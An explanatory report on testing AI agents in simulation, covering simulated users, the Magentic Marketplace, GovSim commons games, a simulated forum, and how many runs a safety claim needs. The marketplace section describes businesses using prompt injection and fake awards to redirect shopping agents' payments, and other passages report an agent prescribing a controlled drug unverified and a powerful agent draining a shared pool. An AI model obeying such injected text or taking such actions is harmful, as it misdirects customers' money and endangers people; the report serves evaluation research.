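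Chance in the trial runs cannot explain the differences between groups of people, because all groups used the same 18 tasks. The table covers participants aged 18 to 34.

| Group | Calibration error (points) | Success rate with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| US, white speakers of Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, Black speakers of African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

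Simulated users represented speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian participants worst. Across all ages in the United States, the agent succeeded with 50.6 percent of white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent of Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1 percent compared with 33.4 percent, although only 22 of the Black speakers were in that age group. The differences between countries were not statistically significant. A company that tested its agent only with simulated users would not see that it served some customers much worse than others.

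Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people in the US and 31 language models play the user across all 165 shop and airline tasks, with three people per task. The agent, which always ran on GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6 percent of conversations with people and in up to 77.8 percent with simulated users. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people. It succeeded less often with the four models trained specifically to imitate users or human-like behavior, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the task instructions, not to greater realism.

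The human figures are also an imperfect standard. In both studies, the participants were playing customers with invented orders, so they had no money or holiday at stake. Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to discard conversations in which participants had not followed the instructions or had answered the final survey carelessly. In a sample of 51 conversations, the model rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. This filter may have removed some of the confused or impatient people whom simulated users fail to imitate. If so, the true gap between simulated and human users is larger than the measured one.

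### Too cooperative and too articulate

In one conversation, the agent asked a customer for a name and ZIP code. The human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and added that it unfortunately didn't remember the order number. The simulated conversation took three turns, and the human one took eight. People wrote three words or fewer in 29 percent of their turns, while GPT-4o did so in 1 percent. GPT-4o used polite expressions in 49 percent of its turns, and people did in 15 percent. Seshadri and colleagues also found that simulated users were about twice as polite as people and asked about twice as many questions.

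Simulated users also tend to give too much information early on. Real customers often leave out the order number until the agent asks, and may not know it even then. An agent that can only handle complete requests will therefore do well in simulation but badly with real customers.

When something goes wrong, people complain or repeat themselves. One participant whose agent had pulled up the wrong booking wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. The simulated user in the same task apologized and let the agent add bags to the wrong booking. GPT-4o changed its approach or request in 19 percent of turns, compared with 8 percent for people. These figures come from matching words and phrases in all turns, so they describe how users talk in general and don't show how they react to a particular error.

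The cooperativeness of simulated users can lead a developer to fix the wrong problem. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent for 49 percent of the failures with simulated users but only 24.5 percent of those with people, where most failures began with the user misunderstanding the task or following only part of it. A developer who relied on the simulation would concentrate on the agent's use of tools, even though user confusion is the more common problem in conversations with people.

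More capable models are not reliably better at standing in for human users. Zhou and colleagues scored how closely simulated users matched human participants on a scale from 0 to 100, combining style, information, clarification, reactions to errors, task success and user ratings. One group of human participants scored 92.7 when compared with another. The best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, ahead of newer and stronger models.

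Telling a model to act more like a human helps only partly. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. The share of polite turns fell from 44 to 28 percent, still well above the 11 percent for people on the same tasks. But the model expressed emotion less often, and the share of its turns containing a long dash rose from 59 to 73 percent, compared with 1.7 percent for people. Its overall score dropped from 70.9 to 64.6. Habits such as frequent long dashes might also help the model under test recognize that it is in an experiment.

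Adding a nationality gave equally mixed results. When Seshadri and colleagues gave simulated users a typical local name and a home city, the calibration error fell by 7.9 points for India and rose by 8.6 for Kenya.

### Too uniform

A simulated population can match real people on average and still lack unusual individuals. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies that used language models to simulate social behavior. Fourteen compared their results with some kind of evidence about people. All 14 checked the average, but only nine checked the variance, a measure of how much individuals differ. Seven of those nine found less variance in the simulation than among people.

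A language model learns to predict likely text, so training favors common ways of thinking and speaking over rare ones. Wu and colleagues call the result an "average persona". In their example, players of a game choose a number and try to come closest to two-thirds of the average choice. GPT-4 often chose 33, 50 and 66, as people do, but it rarely chose the many other numbers people also pick. Giving each agent a different persona doesn't necessarily solve this, because agents with different biographies can still act alike.

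The same problem appears in simulations of how people protect their data, which matter for agents that handle passwords, payments and private files. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Behaviors?*, built 30 tests from 15 published studies of human participants. One test asks whether people shred or burn personal documents before throwing them away, on a scale from 1 to 5. When the personas described a general attitude to privacy, 461 of 759 agents answered 5 and the rest answered 2, 3 or 4. In that group, 125 agents mentioned practical obstacles such as not owning a shredder. When the personas described attitudes to the test's specific subject, 754 answered 5.

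More detail can therefore make a simulated population less varied, but it sometimes helps. In another test, agents decided whether to give a website their real information. With the general personas, nearly all gave false information whether or not the site linked to a privacy policy. With the more specific personas, all 100 gave false information without the link, but only 21 did with it. Human participants had also trusted the site more when it had the link. Li and colleagues found no type of persona that worked best for both attitudes and behavior.

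The twelve models averaged between 50 and 64 points out of 100 across all tests. Smaller models often beat larger ones from the same family. GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, scored 10 points higher than GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues suggest that capable models are too accurate to imitate the shortcuts people take. The models averaged 56 points on the tests of behavior, but a simulation in which the experimental change has no effect scores 50 on these tests, so a score near 50 is close to a failure. A larger effect also scores higher, even when it is much larger than the effect in people.

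Low variance matters most for failures that only unusual users trigger, because simulated users can match the average person and still include too few extreme ones. Suppose, for illustration, that people's patience follows a bell curve, and that an agent does something harmful only when a user's patience is more than two standard deviations below average. About 2.3 percent of people are that impatient. If simulated users have the same average but half the spread, that threshold is four standard deviations below their average, and only about 1 in 30,000 falls below it. A test with 1,000 simulated users would probably miss the failure, even though about 23 of 1,000 real customers would trigger it.

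### When the ranking survives and when the failure disappears

A developer who only wants to know which of two models makes the better agent may not need realistic simulated users. An error that inflates both agents' scores equally doesn't change their ranking, and neither do unequal errors if they differ by less than the real gap between the agents. But the ranking can reverse if simulated users are too cooperative and this helps the weaker agent more. Suppose agent 1 asks a question whenever a request is unclear and succeeds with 70 percent of people, while agent 2 guesses and succeeds with 60 percent. If simulated users explain everything at the start, agent 1's questions bring no benefit, and agent 1 might score 76 percent while agent 2 scores 78 percent.

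The two studies with real people can't show how often this happens, because each tested people with only one agent. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their work with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, and the ranking of five simulated users stayed largely the same, but they did not rank the agents in this check. They recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking of the agents holds.

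Until someone does this, a ranking is most believable when the gap between agents is large and their order stays the same across several different simulated users. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model that played the user, the same agent's success rate moved from 67.0 to 75.9 percent. So if two agents are tested with different simulated users and score a few points apart, either could be the better one. Rankings are also more reliable when the agents differ in something the user hardly affects, such as whether they change the right database entry once the customer's request is clear.

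Tests with simulated users can miss failures that start with the user. If no simulated user gets angry, gives a wrong order number or agrees to something without understanding it, a developer cannot see how any model responds to this behavior, and adding more conversations of the same kind will not help. An agent could pass the entire test and then cancel the wrong order for a real customer who typed "yes" to end the conversation.

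When an agent fails with an easy simulated user, the failure is usually worth acting on even if the user is unrealistic. An agent that sends a refund to the wrong account for a patient, precise customer has a fault that the developer should fix. The failure rate is less reliable, because simulated users sometimes make a task harder. This may have happened on the tasks where people succeeded and the simulated user never did.

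The same reasoning applies to malicious users. In one *HAICOSYSTEM* simulation, an agent followed the user's instructions and prescribed a controlled drug to a patient without verifying anything. This shows that the agent can make that mistake, whatever the user's motive. When an attempt to misuse an agent fails, the agent may be safe, or GPT-4o may be bad at playing a malicious user. Its safety training could make it give up sooner than a person with money at stake, who can also try again later with a different story. A developer who wants to rule out such failures needs human attackers, or simulated ones that exploit known weaknesses as often as people do.

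## Agent markets and shared resources as test environments

A shopping agent acts for a customer instead of pretending to be one, so researchers can learn about AI systems from a simulated market of such agents even if it does not resemble a market of people. Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace is one such market, and GovSim is a set of games in which agents share a natural resource. Both give the agents a defined task and score the whole group's result, whereas nobody can calculate the best possible outcome for a simulated town like Smallville or Emergence World. Neither study compares its agents with human participants, so the results are evidence about AI systems rather than people.

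### How the simulated market works

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) gives every customer and every business its own agent. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, all fictional. The businesses are either Mexican restaurants or contractors. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two amenities, such as crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent has the request and the usual price, but no information on which restaurants can meet the request. Each business's agent has information on its own menu, prices and amenities.

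An agent has five possible actions. The customer agent searches a catalog of names and descriptions, then sends text messages to some of the businesses. A business agent answers questions and can send an order proposal with items and prices. The customer agent accepts by sending a payment that refers to the proposal. The fifth action is collecting new messages.

Bansal and colleagues score each purchase as follows:

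U = V · F − P

A customer's gain from a purchase is its value minus its price. A purchase that includes everything the customer asked for is worth twice the average price of the items, and one that is missing anything is worth nothing. Suppose the items cost $15 on average, so a complete purchase is worth $30. A restaurant that meets the whole request for $14 leaves the customer $16 better off, while one that charges $12 but lacks the requested outdoor seating leaves the customer $12 worse off. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses over all customers. The rule exaggerates some mistakes, since few people would consider a meal worthless without outdoor seating, but it lets the researchers calculate the best possible total.

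### More choice, worse purchases

The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and ran each experiment five times. With an ordinary keyword search, the commercial models did better than a buyer who always picks the cheapest restaurant with the right menu but knows nothing about its amenities, so their conversations with the business agents had produced useful information. When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, several models came close to the optimum.

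Longer lists of search results lowered welfare. The table gives approximate welfare figures from Microsoft's blog post *Magentic Marketplace*, where the optimum is about 2,200.

| Model | Up to 3 search results | Up to 100 search results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 2,000 | 1,100 to 1,400 |
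| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 |

The post gives 1,400 for GPT-5 in its text but about 1,100 in its chart. The lower figure fits the 44 percent drop in the paper.

Contacting more businesses did not solve the problem. Gemini sent more than 100 messages per customer when the list was long, and its welfare still fell. Bansal and colleagues suspect that conversations with unsuitable businesses fill the text the model has to read, and that the first proposals to arrive are then more likely to be bad. They did not test this explanation separately.

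### First offers and false claims

The order of the search results had little effect on the leading commercial models' choices, but the order in which offers arrived had a large effect. GPT-4o always accepted the first offer, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 93 percent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 87 percent and the open model GPT-OSS-20B 80 percent. Bansal and colleagues estimated that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

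That ratio is imprecise. The published rates are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests about 15 purchases per model in each test. That is enough to detect a strong preference but too few to measure its size. For GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, the first offer was only 4.5 times as likely to win as the third. Taking the first offer isn't always a mistake, because the later ones may be no better. A scaffold that held every offer until a deadline would show whether the models prefer the first offer or just buy as soon as they can.

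Newer research suggests that the order of options still matters. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found that AI shoppers strongly favor whatever comes first, and *PriceBench* (2026) requires a model to pass a check for order effects before its choices count as preferences. Sellers could exploit such a bias by paying for top positions. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) notes that this would work even if the platform did not understand why.

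Bansal and colleagues also let businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. Some used fake awards, invented reviews or warnings about food poisoning at competitors. Others used prompt injection, which is text written to look like an instruction to the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini usually sent the manipulative business fewer than one of three possible payments, although the strongest injection apparently cut Gemini's payments to honest restaurants to 1.6 out of 3. Microsoft reports that prompt injection redirected every payment by GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and the small model Qwen3-4B.

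Resistance to fake awards in this market may not carry over to other settings. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), three models chose between a real brand and an invented one with identical specifications, and normally favored the real one. Claims of expert approval or popularity overcame that preference 50 to 73 percent of the time, while sales pressure, such as low-stock warnings, did so only 10 to 13 percent of the time. For the GPT model, the rate rose from 15 to 92.5 percent as the claims of expert approval became more aggressive, so a developer who tested only one strength of claim could misjudge how easily the model is swayed.

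### A lake shared by five agents

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, introduced GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation. Five agents, all running on the same model, fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, and the software removes all the catches at once. A simulated mayor then announces what everyone caught, and the agents discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the limit:

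h′ = min(100, 2(h − H))

Here h is the stock at the start of the month, H is the total catch and h′ is the next month's stock. The agents can take half the stock without shrinking it, so a full lake supports a monthly catch of 10 tons per agent. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses. A run lasts at most 12 months.

Suppose each agent takes 11 tons instead of 10.

| Month | Stock at the start | Total catch | Left over | After doubling |
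|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 55 | 45 | 90 |
| 2 | 90 | 55 | 35 | 70 |
| 3 | 70 | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

If each agent takes 11 tons a month instead of 10, the fishery collapses in four months. The shortfall from a full lake doubles every month and grows by another 10 tons, from 10 to 30 to 70. Each agent ends up with about 39 tons, compared with 120 tons over 12 months at 10 tons a month. The fishery also collapses in four months if four agents take 10 tons and the fifth takes 15.

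Piatti and colleagues also used two other stories with identical arithmetic, one about shepherds who share a pasture and one about factory owners who pollute a river. The table shows how often the resource lasted all 12 months in the original experiments, with five runs for each model and story.

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | River | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | 53% |
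| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Qwen-110B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The other models never managed it. Results also varied greatly with the story. Claude 3 Opus preserved the pasture in four of five runs but ruined the river in the first month of every run. A developer who tested only the fishery would have given GPT-4 Turbo a perfect score. Agents can also preserve a resource without using it well. GPT-4o preserved the fishery in every run but caught only 71 of the possible 120 tons per agent.

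Many of the failures probably came from poor reasoning about consequences rather than greed. When models chose a harvest on their own, they picked a sustainable amount at most 30 percent of the time. Piatti and colleagues then added a sentence with the sustainable limit and a warning that the resource would shrink if everyone exceeded it. Survival increased by an average of four months, and Claude 3 Haiku went from zero successful fishery runs to five out of five. The added sentence gives the model the result of the calculation, but it also implies that conservation is the expected answer, so the experiment does not fully separate poor reasoning from greed.

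### Newer models in changed games

The 2024 figures are out of date, and later studies are hard to compare with them because most change the rules. Some also use older models. For example, *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3.

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Five agents fish a shared lake, and each needs 7 tons per round and drops out permanently if its catch and savings fall short. The lake could supply 50 tons per round and the agents needed only 35, but at least one agent survived to the end in only 72.5 percent of the 40 runs, and only 52.5 percent of runs avoided starvation entirely. When the agents could also write and vote on laws, 75 percent of runs avoided starvation. Rehm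 concludes that self-government helps when fish are plentiful, but the difference is not statistically significant after correction for the study's six comparisons (p = 0.21).

Giving one agent more power than the others can reverse a good result. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) describes a game in which four agents share a pool of money that doubles each round. The game is more forgiving than GovSim because every agent also receives a share of whatever remains. When the agents were equals, GPT-5, o3 and GPT-4o each preserved the pool in all five runs. When one agent acted last and could take as much as it liked, GPT-5 failed in every run, after an average of 3.8 rounds, while the older GPT-4o still succeeded in all five. GPT-5 succeeded in every run when there was a limit on what the last agent could take.

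A single bad participant can also collapse the fishery. In *Social Priors* (2026), a reference model kept it going for 12 months in all five runs. When the researchers replaced one of the five agents with a model from their antisocial training condition, none of the 15 runs lasted that long, and the average was 3.7 months. Piatti and colleagues had earlier added a newcomer prompted not to care about the future of the fish, and the fishery survived in all five runs. The two experiments used different models, and the newcomer arrived after the others had spent three months establishing a norm. But the contrast suggests that testers should not rely on a selfish persona to show what a model trained to be antisocial would do.

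### What a defined task buys and what it costs

The main benefit of shared-resource tests is that the best outcome is known, so researchers can check whether success was possible before blaming the agents for a failure. In the fishing test, for example, 10 tons each is the largest equal catch that keeps a full lake full, whereas nobody knows how many laws a good town should pass. *Kant-Q* (2026) describes a learning program with no language model that finds the 10-ton solution by trial and error, and each of its agents catches the full 120 tons. *Draining the Energy Commons* compares its agents with two calculated standards, one for a planner who looks after the whole group and one for parties who don't cooperate.

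GovSim is also cheap to repeat. In 2024, a full run cost from $0.30 with Claude 3 Haiku to $30 with GPT-4, a small fraction of the cost of Smallville's single run. Failure is also easier to recognize than in Emergence World, because a run fails if the stock falls below 5 tons.

One drawback is that the agents play a familiar game. The overused pasture is a textbook example in economics, and a model that recognizes it may give the textbook answer but not be cautious in a less familiar situation. The agents also have few options. In the version of GovSim used by *Theory of Scene* (2026), which removes the discussion, an agent's only action each round is to name a whole number from 0 to 100.

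Adding actions to the basic game can reveal behavior that the game alone would not. Rehm let agents pass laws that removed a member when there were too few fish for everyone. In a controlled test, the same law won 8 percent of votes when the ballot named the agent it would remove at once and 55 percent when the removal would happen later, a difference that fish counts could not have shown.

The games are also short. In two runs that Borah describes, the most powerful agent took little until the final round and then took a large share. Both runs counted as successes under the scoring, but an agent running a service with no fixed end date would face a different choice. Magentic Marketplace has no repeat business, so a restaurant that lies about its awards cannot lose its reputation.

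### How close the tests come to real use

Of the two, Magentic Marketplace is closer to existing products. Shopping assistants such as OpenAI's Operator can already make purchases on websites, and Shopify and Salesforce offer agents to businesses. Markets with agents on both sides are less established, but Google has launched a payment protocol for agents, with more than 60 partners including Mastercard and PayPal. The simulation still leaves out refunds, reviews and customers who change their minds.

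In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a small real market, agents bought and sold employees' belongings over the company's chat system without asking anyone to approve a deal. It lasted a week in 2025, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Ran Strange AI Marketplace With Agents Buying And Selling*. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic ran a pilot called Project Deal where AI agents represented employees* (2026) reports 69 participants and 186 deals worth more than $4,000. Anthropic ran four versions in parallel. People with stronger models got better deals, and those who did worse did not seem to notice. The consumer welfare total in Magentic Marketplace would not show this gap, because it combines all customers.

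The chat system gave agents their turns in random order, so a business could not win simply by answering faster. The first-offer problem may therefore depend as much on a market's rules as on the model, and a market operator could change those rules without waiting for a better model.

GovSim, in which five chatbots manage a fishery, is much further from actual use, since no company is known to use chatbots this way. The closest cases are hypothetical or proposed, such as assistants that compete for a limited online service or agents that share stored electricity. Operators of such systems would probably set quotas or prices instead of relying on the agents' restraint, and the agents might have no way to talk to one another. Piatti and colleagues found 22 percent more overuse among the stronger models of 2024 when they removed the agents' discussion, so GovSim's standard results may be too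 optimistic for systems in which agents cannot negotiate.

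## A simulated forum run thirty times, and how many runs a claim needs

GovSim and Magentic Marketplace ran each setting about five times, which is more than Smallville's single run but possibly too few to distinguish a property of the model from luck. In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) simulated a month on a technology forum 30 times and compared the results with 30 real months. Their agents stand in for people, so the comparison tests how well a simulation imitates a human community. The study used only one fairly small open model, which limits what it shows about AI systems.

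### Thirty simulated months and thirty real ones

The real forum was v/technology, a section of Voat, a defunct site that resembled Reddit. Tomašević and colleagues used ten 30-day periods of its history to set how often simulated users join, leave and post. They then compared the simulation with a separate set of 30 periods.

Each run started with 50 agents, and daily arrivals brought the total to about 610 over the month. All of them used Dolphin Mistral 24B, an "uncensored" model, because ordinary chat models tend to be too agreeable for a quarrelsome forum. Each persona had an age, interests, one of four right-of-center political outlooks and a propensity for toxic language. On its turn, an agent could do nothing or choose between two randomly selected activities, such as commenting or sharing a link that Voat users had posted. Agents had no memory of earlier turns and saw at most three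 earlier messages when they opened a thread.

The table gives averages, with the standard deviation between runs or between real months in parentheses.

| Measure | Simulation | Voat |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 610 (30) | 591 (170) |
| Threads started | 593 (32) | 569 (146) |
| Active users per day | 37.3 (1.4) | 32.7 (9.8) |
| Comments | 904 (46) | 733 (263) |
| Messages per thread | 2.53 (0.08) | 2.25 (0.22) |
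| Toxicity, from 0 to 1 | 0.143 (0.016) | 0.119 (0.020) |
| Connected pairs with repeated contact | 5.9% (1.1) | 8.7% (1.3) |
| Share of the main network in its dense core | 19.6% (2.1) | 5.1% (1.9) |

Tomašević and colleagues count a measure as matching if the 99 percent confidence intervals of the two averages overlap. Users, threads and daily active users matched, partly because they set the simulation's activity levels from the same forum. Overlap is also a lenient standard when the real data vary this much. The interval for Voat's users runs from 505 to 677, so a simulation with 520 users would have passed too. The simulation had 14 percent more daily active users than Voat, but the comparison had only a 47 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size.

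The simulation did not reproduce Voat's pattern of contacts. The most active 1 percent of Voat users typically started 30 percent of the threads, compared with 5 percent in the simulation. Tomašević and colleagues attribute the simulation's lack of dominant users and repeated contact partly to the narrow limits on activity and the agents' lack of memory, which prevents them from seeking out earlier opponents.

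Simulated and real toxicity were fairly close on average, but simulated opening posts were nearly four times as toxic as real ones (0.116 compared with 0.031), while simulated comments were less toxic (0.161 compared with 0.189). In a separate set of 10-day simulations, neutral personas cut toxicity by 47 percent, so much of the toxicity came from the persona text. Those simulations started from an average of 0.459, three times the level of the main runs, so the size of the reduction may not carry over.

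The number of users varied nearly six times as much between real months as between simulated ones. A real forum grows, shrinks and reacts to news, while every simulated month began with the same settings. The 30 runs therefore give a precise estimate of what those settings produce, but they do not reproduce the range of the forum's real months. None of the runs includes a sudden rush of users, so a moderator could not use them to see how a rule would cope with one.

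A single run would have given nearly the same activity totals as 30 runs. The researchers could only know that by repeating the simulation, and other simulations vary much more from run to run.

### Why the run is the unit of evidence

The 30 forum runs contain about 18,000 agents and 45,000 messages but count as only 30 observations, for the same reason that a group of 24 agents settling on a letter counts as one.

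In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) measured how interaction changes copies of one model. Eight copies of a Qwen model, each given one of two private briefs, spent 30 rounds discussing how to divide a budget. Before and after the discussion, they answered a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to budgets. Their answers shifted more than those of copies that had the same briefs but no discussion. The extra shift was about 0.9 points in total across five traits, or just under a fifth of a point per trait.

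Copies that wrote alone for as many turns showed about three-quarters of this extra shift, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. A long history of any kind may therefore matter more than company. To count evidence correctly, researchers also need to know how alike the agents in one run become. Statisticians use the following formula:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · r

Here m is the number of agents per run, and r measures how much more alike agents from the same run are than agents from different runs. Dividing the number of agents by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent agents. Zheng and colleagues estimated r at between −0.08 and 0.13. At the upper end, the design effect for eight agents is 1.9, so they are equivalent to about four independent agents. If r stayed the same in a run with 1,000 agents, they would be equivalent to about eight. At the lower end,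 no correction would be necessary. But nobody can estimate r from a single run, so counting each run as one observation is the safe choice.

Chance events early in a run can also change its outcome. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, gave agents the titles of 48 newly generated songs. Each agent chose four, read the lyrics and recommended the ones it liked. In some runs, later agents saw how many recommendations each song had received, and in the strongest version the most recommended songs also came first in the list. The researchers ran each of 13 models eight times in each version, with 720 agents per run, plus one larger run without the counts.

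Random halves of the population gave almost the same result without the counts, but with them the same model produced different hits in different runs. For all 13 models, when the list was sorted by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal in the run without counts did. A researcher with only one run of 720 agents would have a precise figure for every song but could not tell from it that another run might have a different winner.

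This is evidence about AI systems, and the results vary by model. With sorted lists, results from GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 varied slightly less between runs than people's did in a similar experiment with music downloads. Results from models that do not reason before answering varied more than twice as much as people's, on average. The comparison is rough because the human experiment used different songs and real audio.

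Averages are misleading when runs end in either survival or collapse. Suppose half the runs of a fishing game last the full 12 months and half collapse in month 2. The average survival time is 7 months, although no run ended near month 7. Researchers should report the share of runs that collapsed and, separately, how long the collapsed runs lasted.

The average also depends on when the researchers stop each run. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) describes societies that share a resource, with ten runs per condition and a limit of 50 rounds. A society that survives to the limit counts as lasting 50 rounds, no matter how much longer it would have lasted.

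### What a clean record proves

A developer may run a candidate model several times and see nothing go wrong. If each run has a probability p of a bad outcome, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the probability of a bad outcome per run |
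|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Five clean runs are therefore compatible with a model that fails in almost half of its runs. The single published run of Emergence World's Claude town had zero crimes, which is compatible with crime occurring in almost any share of runs. For larger numbers of runs, the bound is about 3/n, so cutting it by a factor of ten takes about ten times as many runs.

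The developer has to choose the number of runs beforehand and count every one. If one of the 59 runs goes wrong, the developer can no longer claim a bound of 5 percent. A plan that allows for one bad run needs 93 runs to support the same claim.

How low the bound on risk must be depends on how many groups of agents will exist after release. If customers operate 1,000 groups similar to the simulated one, a 1 percent risk for each means about ten failures. The calculation also assumes that the runs resemble deployment, so clean runs of a fishing game, however many there are, can't set a bound on misconduct in an online shop.

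### How many runs it takes to compare two models

Comparing two failure rates usually takes more runs than many studies have used. Suppose one model's societies collapse in 20 percent of runs and another's in 50 percent. A researcher wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, called 80 percent power, and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. The standard approximation for the number of runs per model is:

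n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The two rates are p₁ = 0.2 and p₂ = 0.5, and p̄ is their average, 0.35. The expression in square brackets comes to about 1.86. Its square is 3.46, and dividing by 0.09 gives 38.5, so each model needs 39 runs. A stricter test designed for small counts needs about 45. Smaller differences need many more runs. Telling 20 percent from 30 percent takes about 294 per model.

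If one model succeeds in 20 percent of runs and another in 50 percent, a test with five runs per model has only about a 7 percent chance of detecting the difference. In GovSim's river story, GPT-4o succeeded in two of five runs and Claude 3 Opus in none. Two equally good models would often produce a gap that large.

With three runs per model, a two-sided exact permutation test cannot show a difference at the usual 0.05 level, even if every run of one model scores higher than every run of the other. The test compares the observed split with all the ways of assigning the results to the two models. Six runs can be split evenly in 20 ways, and the most extreme split counts in both directions, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, as Zheng and colleagues point out about parts of their own study. With four runs per model there are 70 ways, and the minimum falls to 2/70, or about 0.03.

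Even so, small numbers of runs are common. *SocioVerse2* (2026) compares ten runs of a rule-based simulation with only three runs per task for each of three language models. *The Energy Society* (2026), in which agents need energy to stay active, uses five runs per setting and advises caution about small differences because results varied so much. In *ODD+LLM* (2026), Downes, Milletich and Hirst reviewed 28 published simulations and could not determine the number of runs for 37 percent of those they scored on this point. That figure is approximate because one person did all the scoring.

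The number of runs a claim needs depends on how much the runs differ. Willis and colleagues simulated how strategies spread by imitation and averaged the results over 100 runs. In Bin Tareaf's main comparisons, each model had 30 nearly identical runs, so almost any difference between two models, however small, was statistically significant. The size of the difference is then more informative than the p-value, and the researcher would learn more from trying a new prompt than from running the same one again.

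### What a seed fixes

A seed is the starting number for a program's random number generator. The same seed produces the same sequence of choices, so a simulation can use it to repeat the agents' personas, starting places, meetings and turn order. Researchers who run the language model on their own machines can also seed the wording of its replies. Tomašević and colleagues ran their model locally and used a different seed for each of their 30 runs. Reusing one seed could have produced the same simulated month every time.

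Researchers have less control over a hosted model, which a company runs on its own servers. Downes and colleagues list three sources of variation on the provider's side: batching several customers' requests, routing requests to different machines, and caching. The simulation software's seed controls none of them. Once one reply differs, another agent reads different text, and the rest of the run can diverge even though every later random number is the same.

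Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. Setting it to zero makes replies more repeatable, but they may still vary because of what happens on the provider's servers. A forum run at zero also tests a setting that customers may not use.

A provider may also change the model itself, which is probably why Claude Sonnet's generosity jumped within days in Wu and Xiao's experiments. Researchers who test one model in March and another in April could mistake such a change for a difference between the models. Alternating runs of the two models over the same days reduces this risk. Recording the exact build would also help, but none of the 28 papers that Downes and colleagues reviewed identified it.

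### When pairing seeds helps

Seeds can also make comparisons more precise. Instead of using new seeds for each model, a researcher runs both models with seed 1, then both with seed 2, and so on, and analyzes the differences within the pairs. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the variance of the average difference over n pairs as

(σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀) / n

The two σ terms are the standard deviations of the outcome under the two conditions, and ρ is the correlation between results that share a seed. Without pairing, the last term in the parentheses disappears. If the two standard deviations are equal, a correlation of 0.9 cuts the variance to a tenth of its unpaired value, so the researcher needs a tenth as many runs for the same precision. Pairing doesn't help if the correlation is zero, and it is worse than using separate seeds if the correlation is negative.

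Sharma tested this in a simulated economy with 100 households and a government that learned its policies by trial and error. The economy contained no language models, so the results are evidence about the statistical method rather than about people or deployed AI agents. Sharma ran each of 22 random seeds twice, once with a universal basic income and once without. In one set of experiments, the income lowered wealth inequality by 0.039 on the Gini index, which runs from 0 to 1. The paired 95 percent interval for the change ran from −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same 44 runs as unpaired gave an interval from −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. To match the narrower interval without pairing, Sharma would have needed roughly 20 times as many runs.

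The gain was large because runs with the same seed had similar outcomes, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.99. Sharma suspects that the seed largely determined which of a few broad tax policies the government learned, while the basic income only changed the details.

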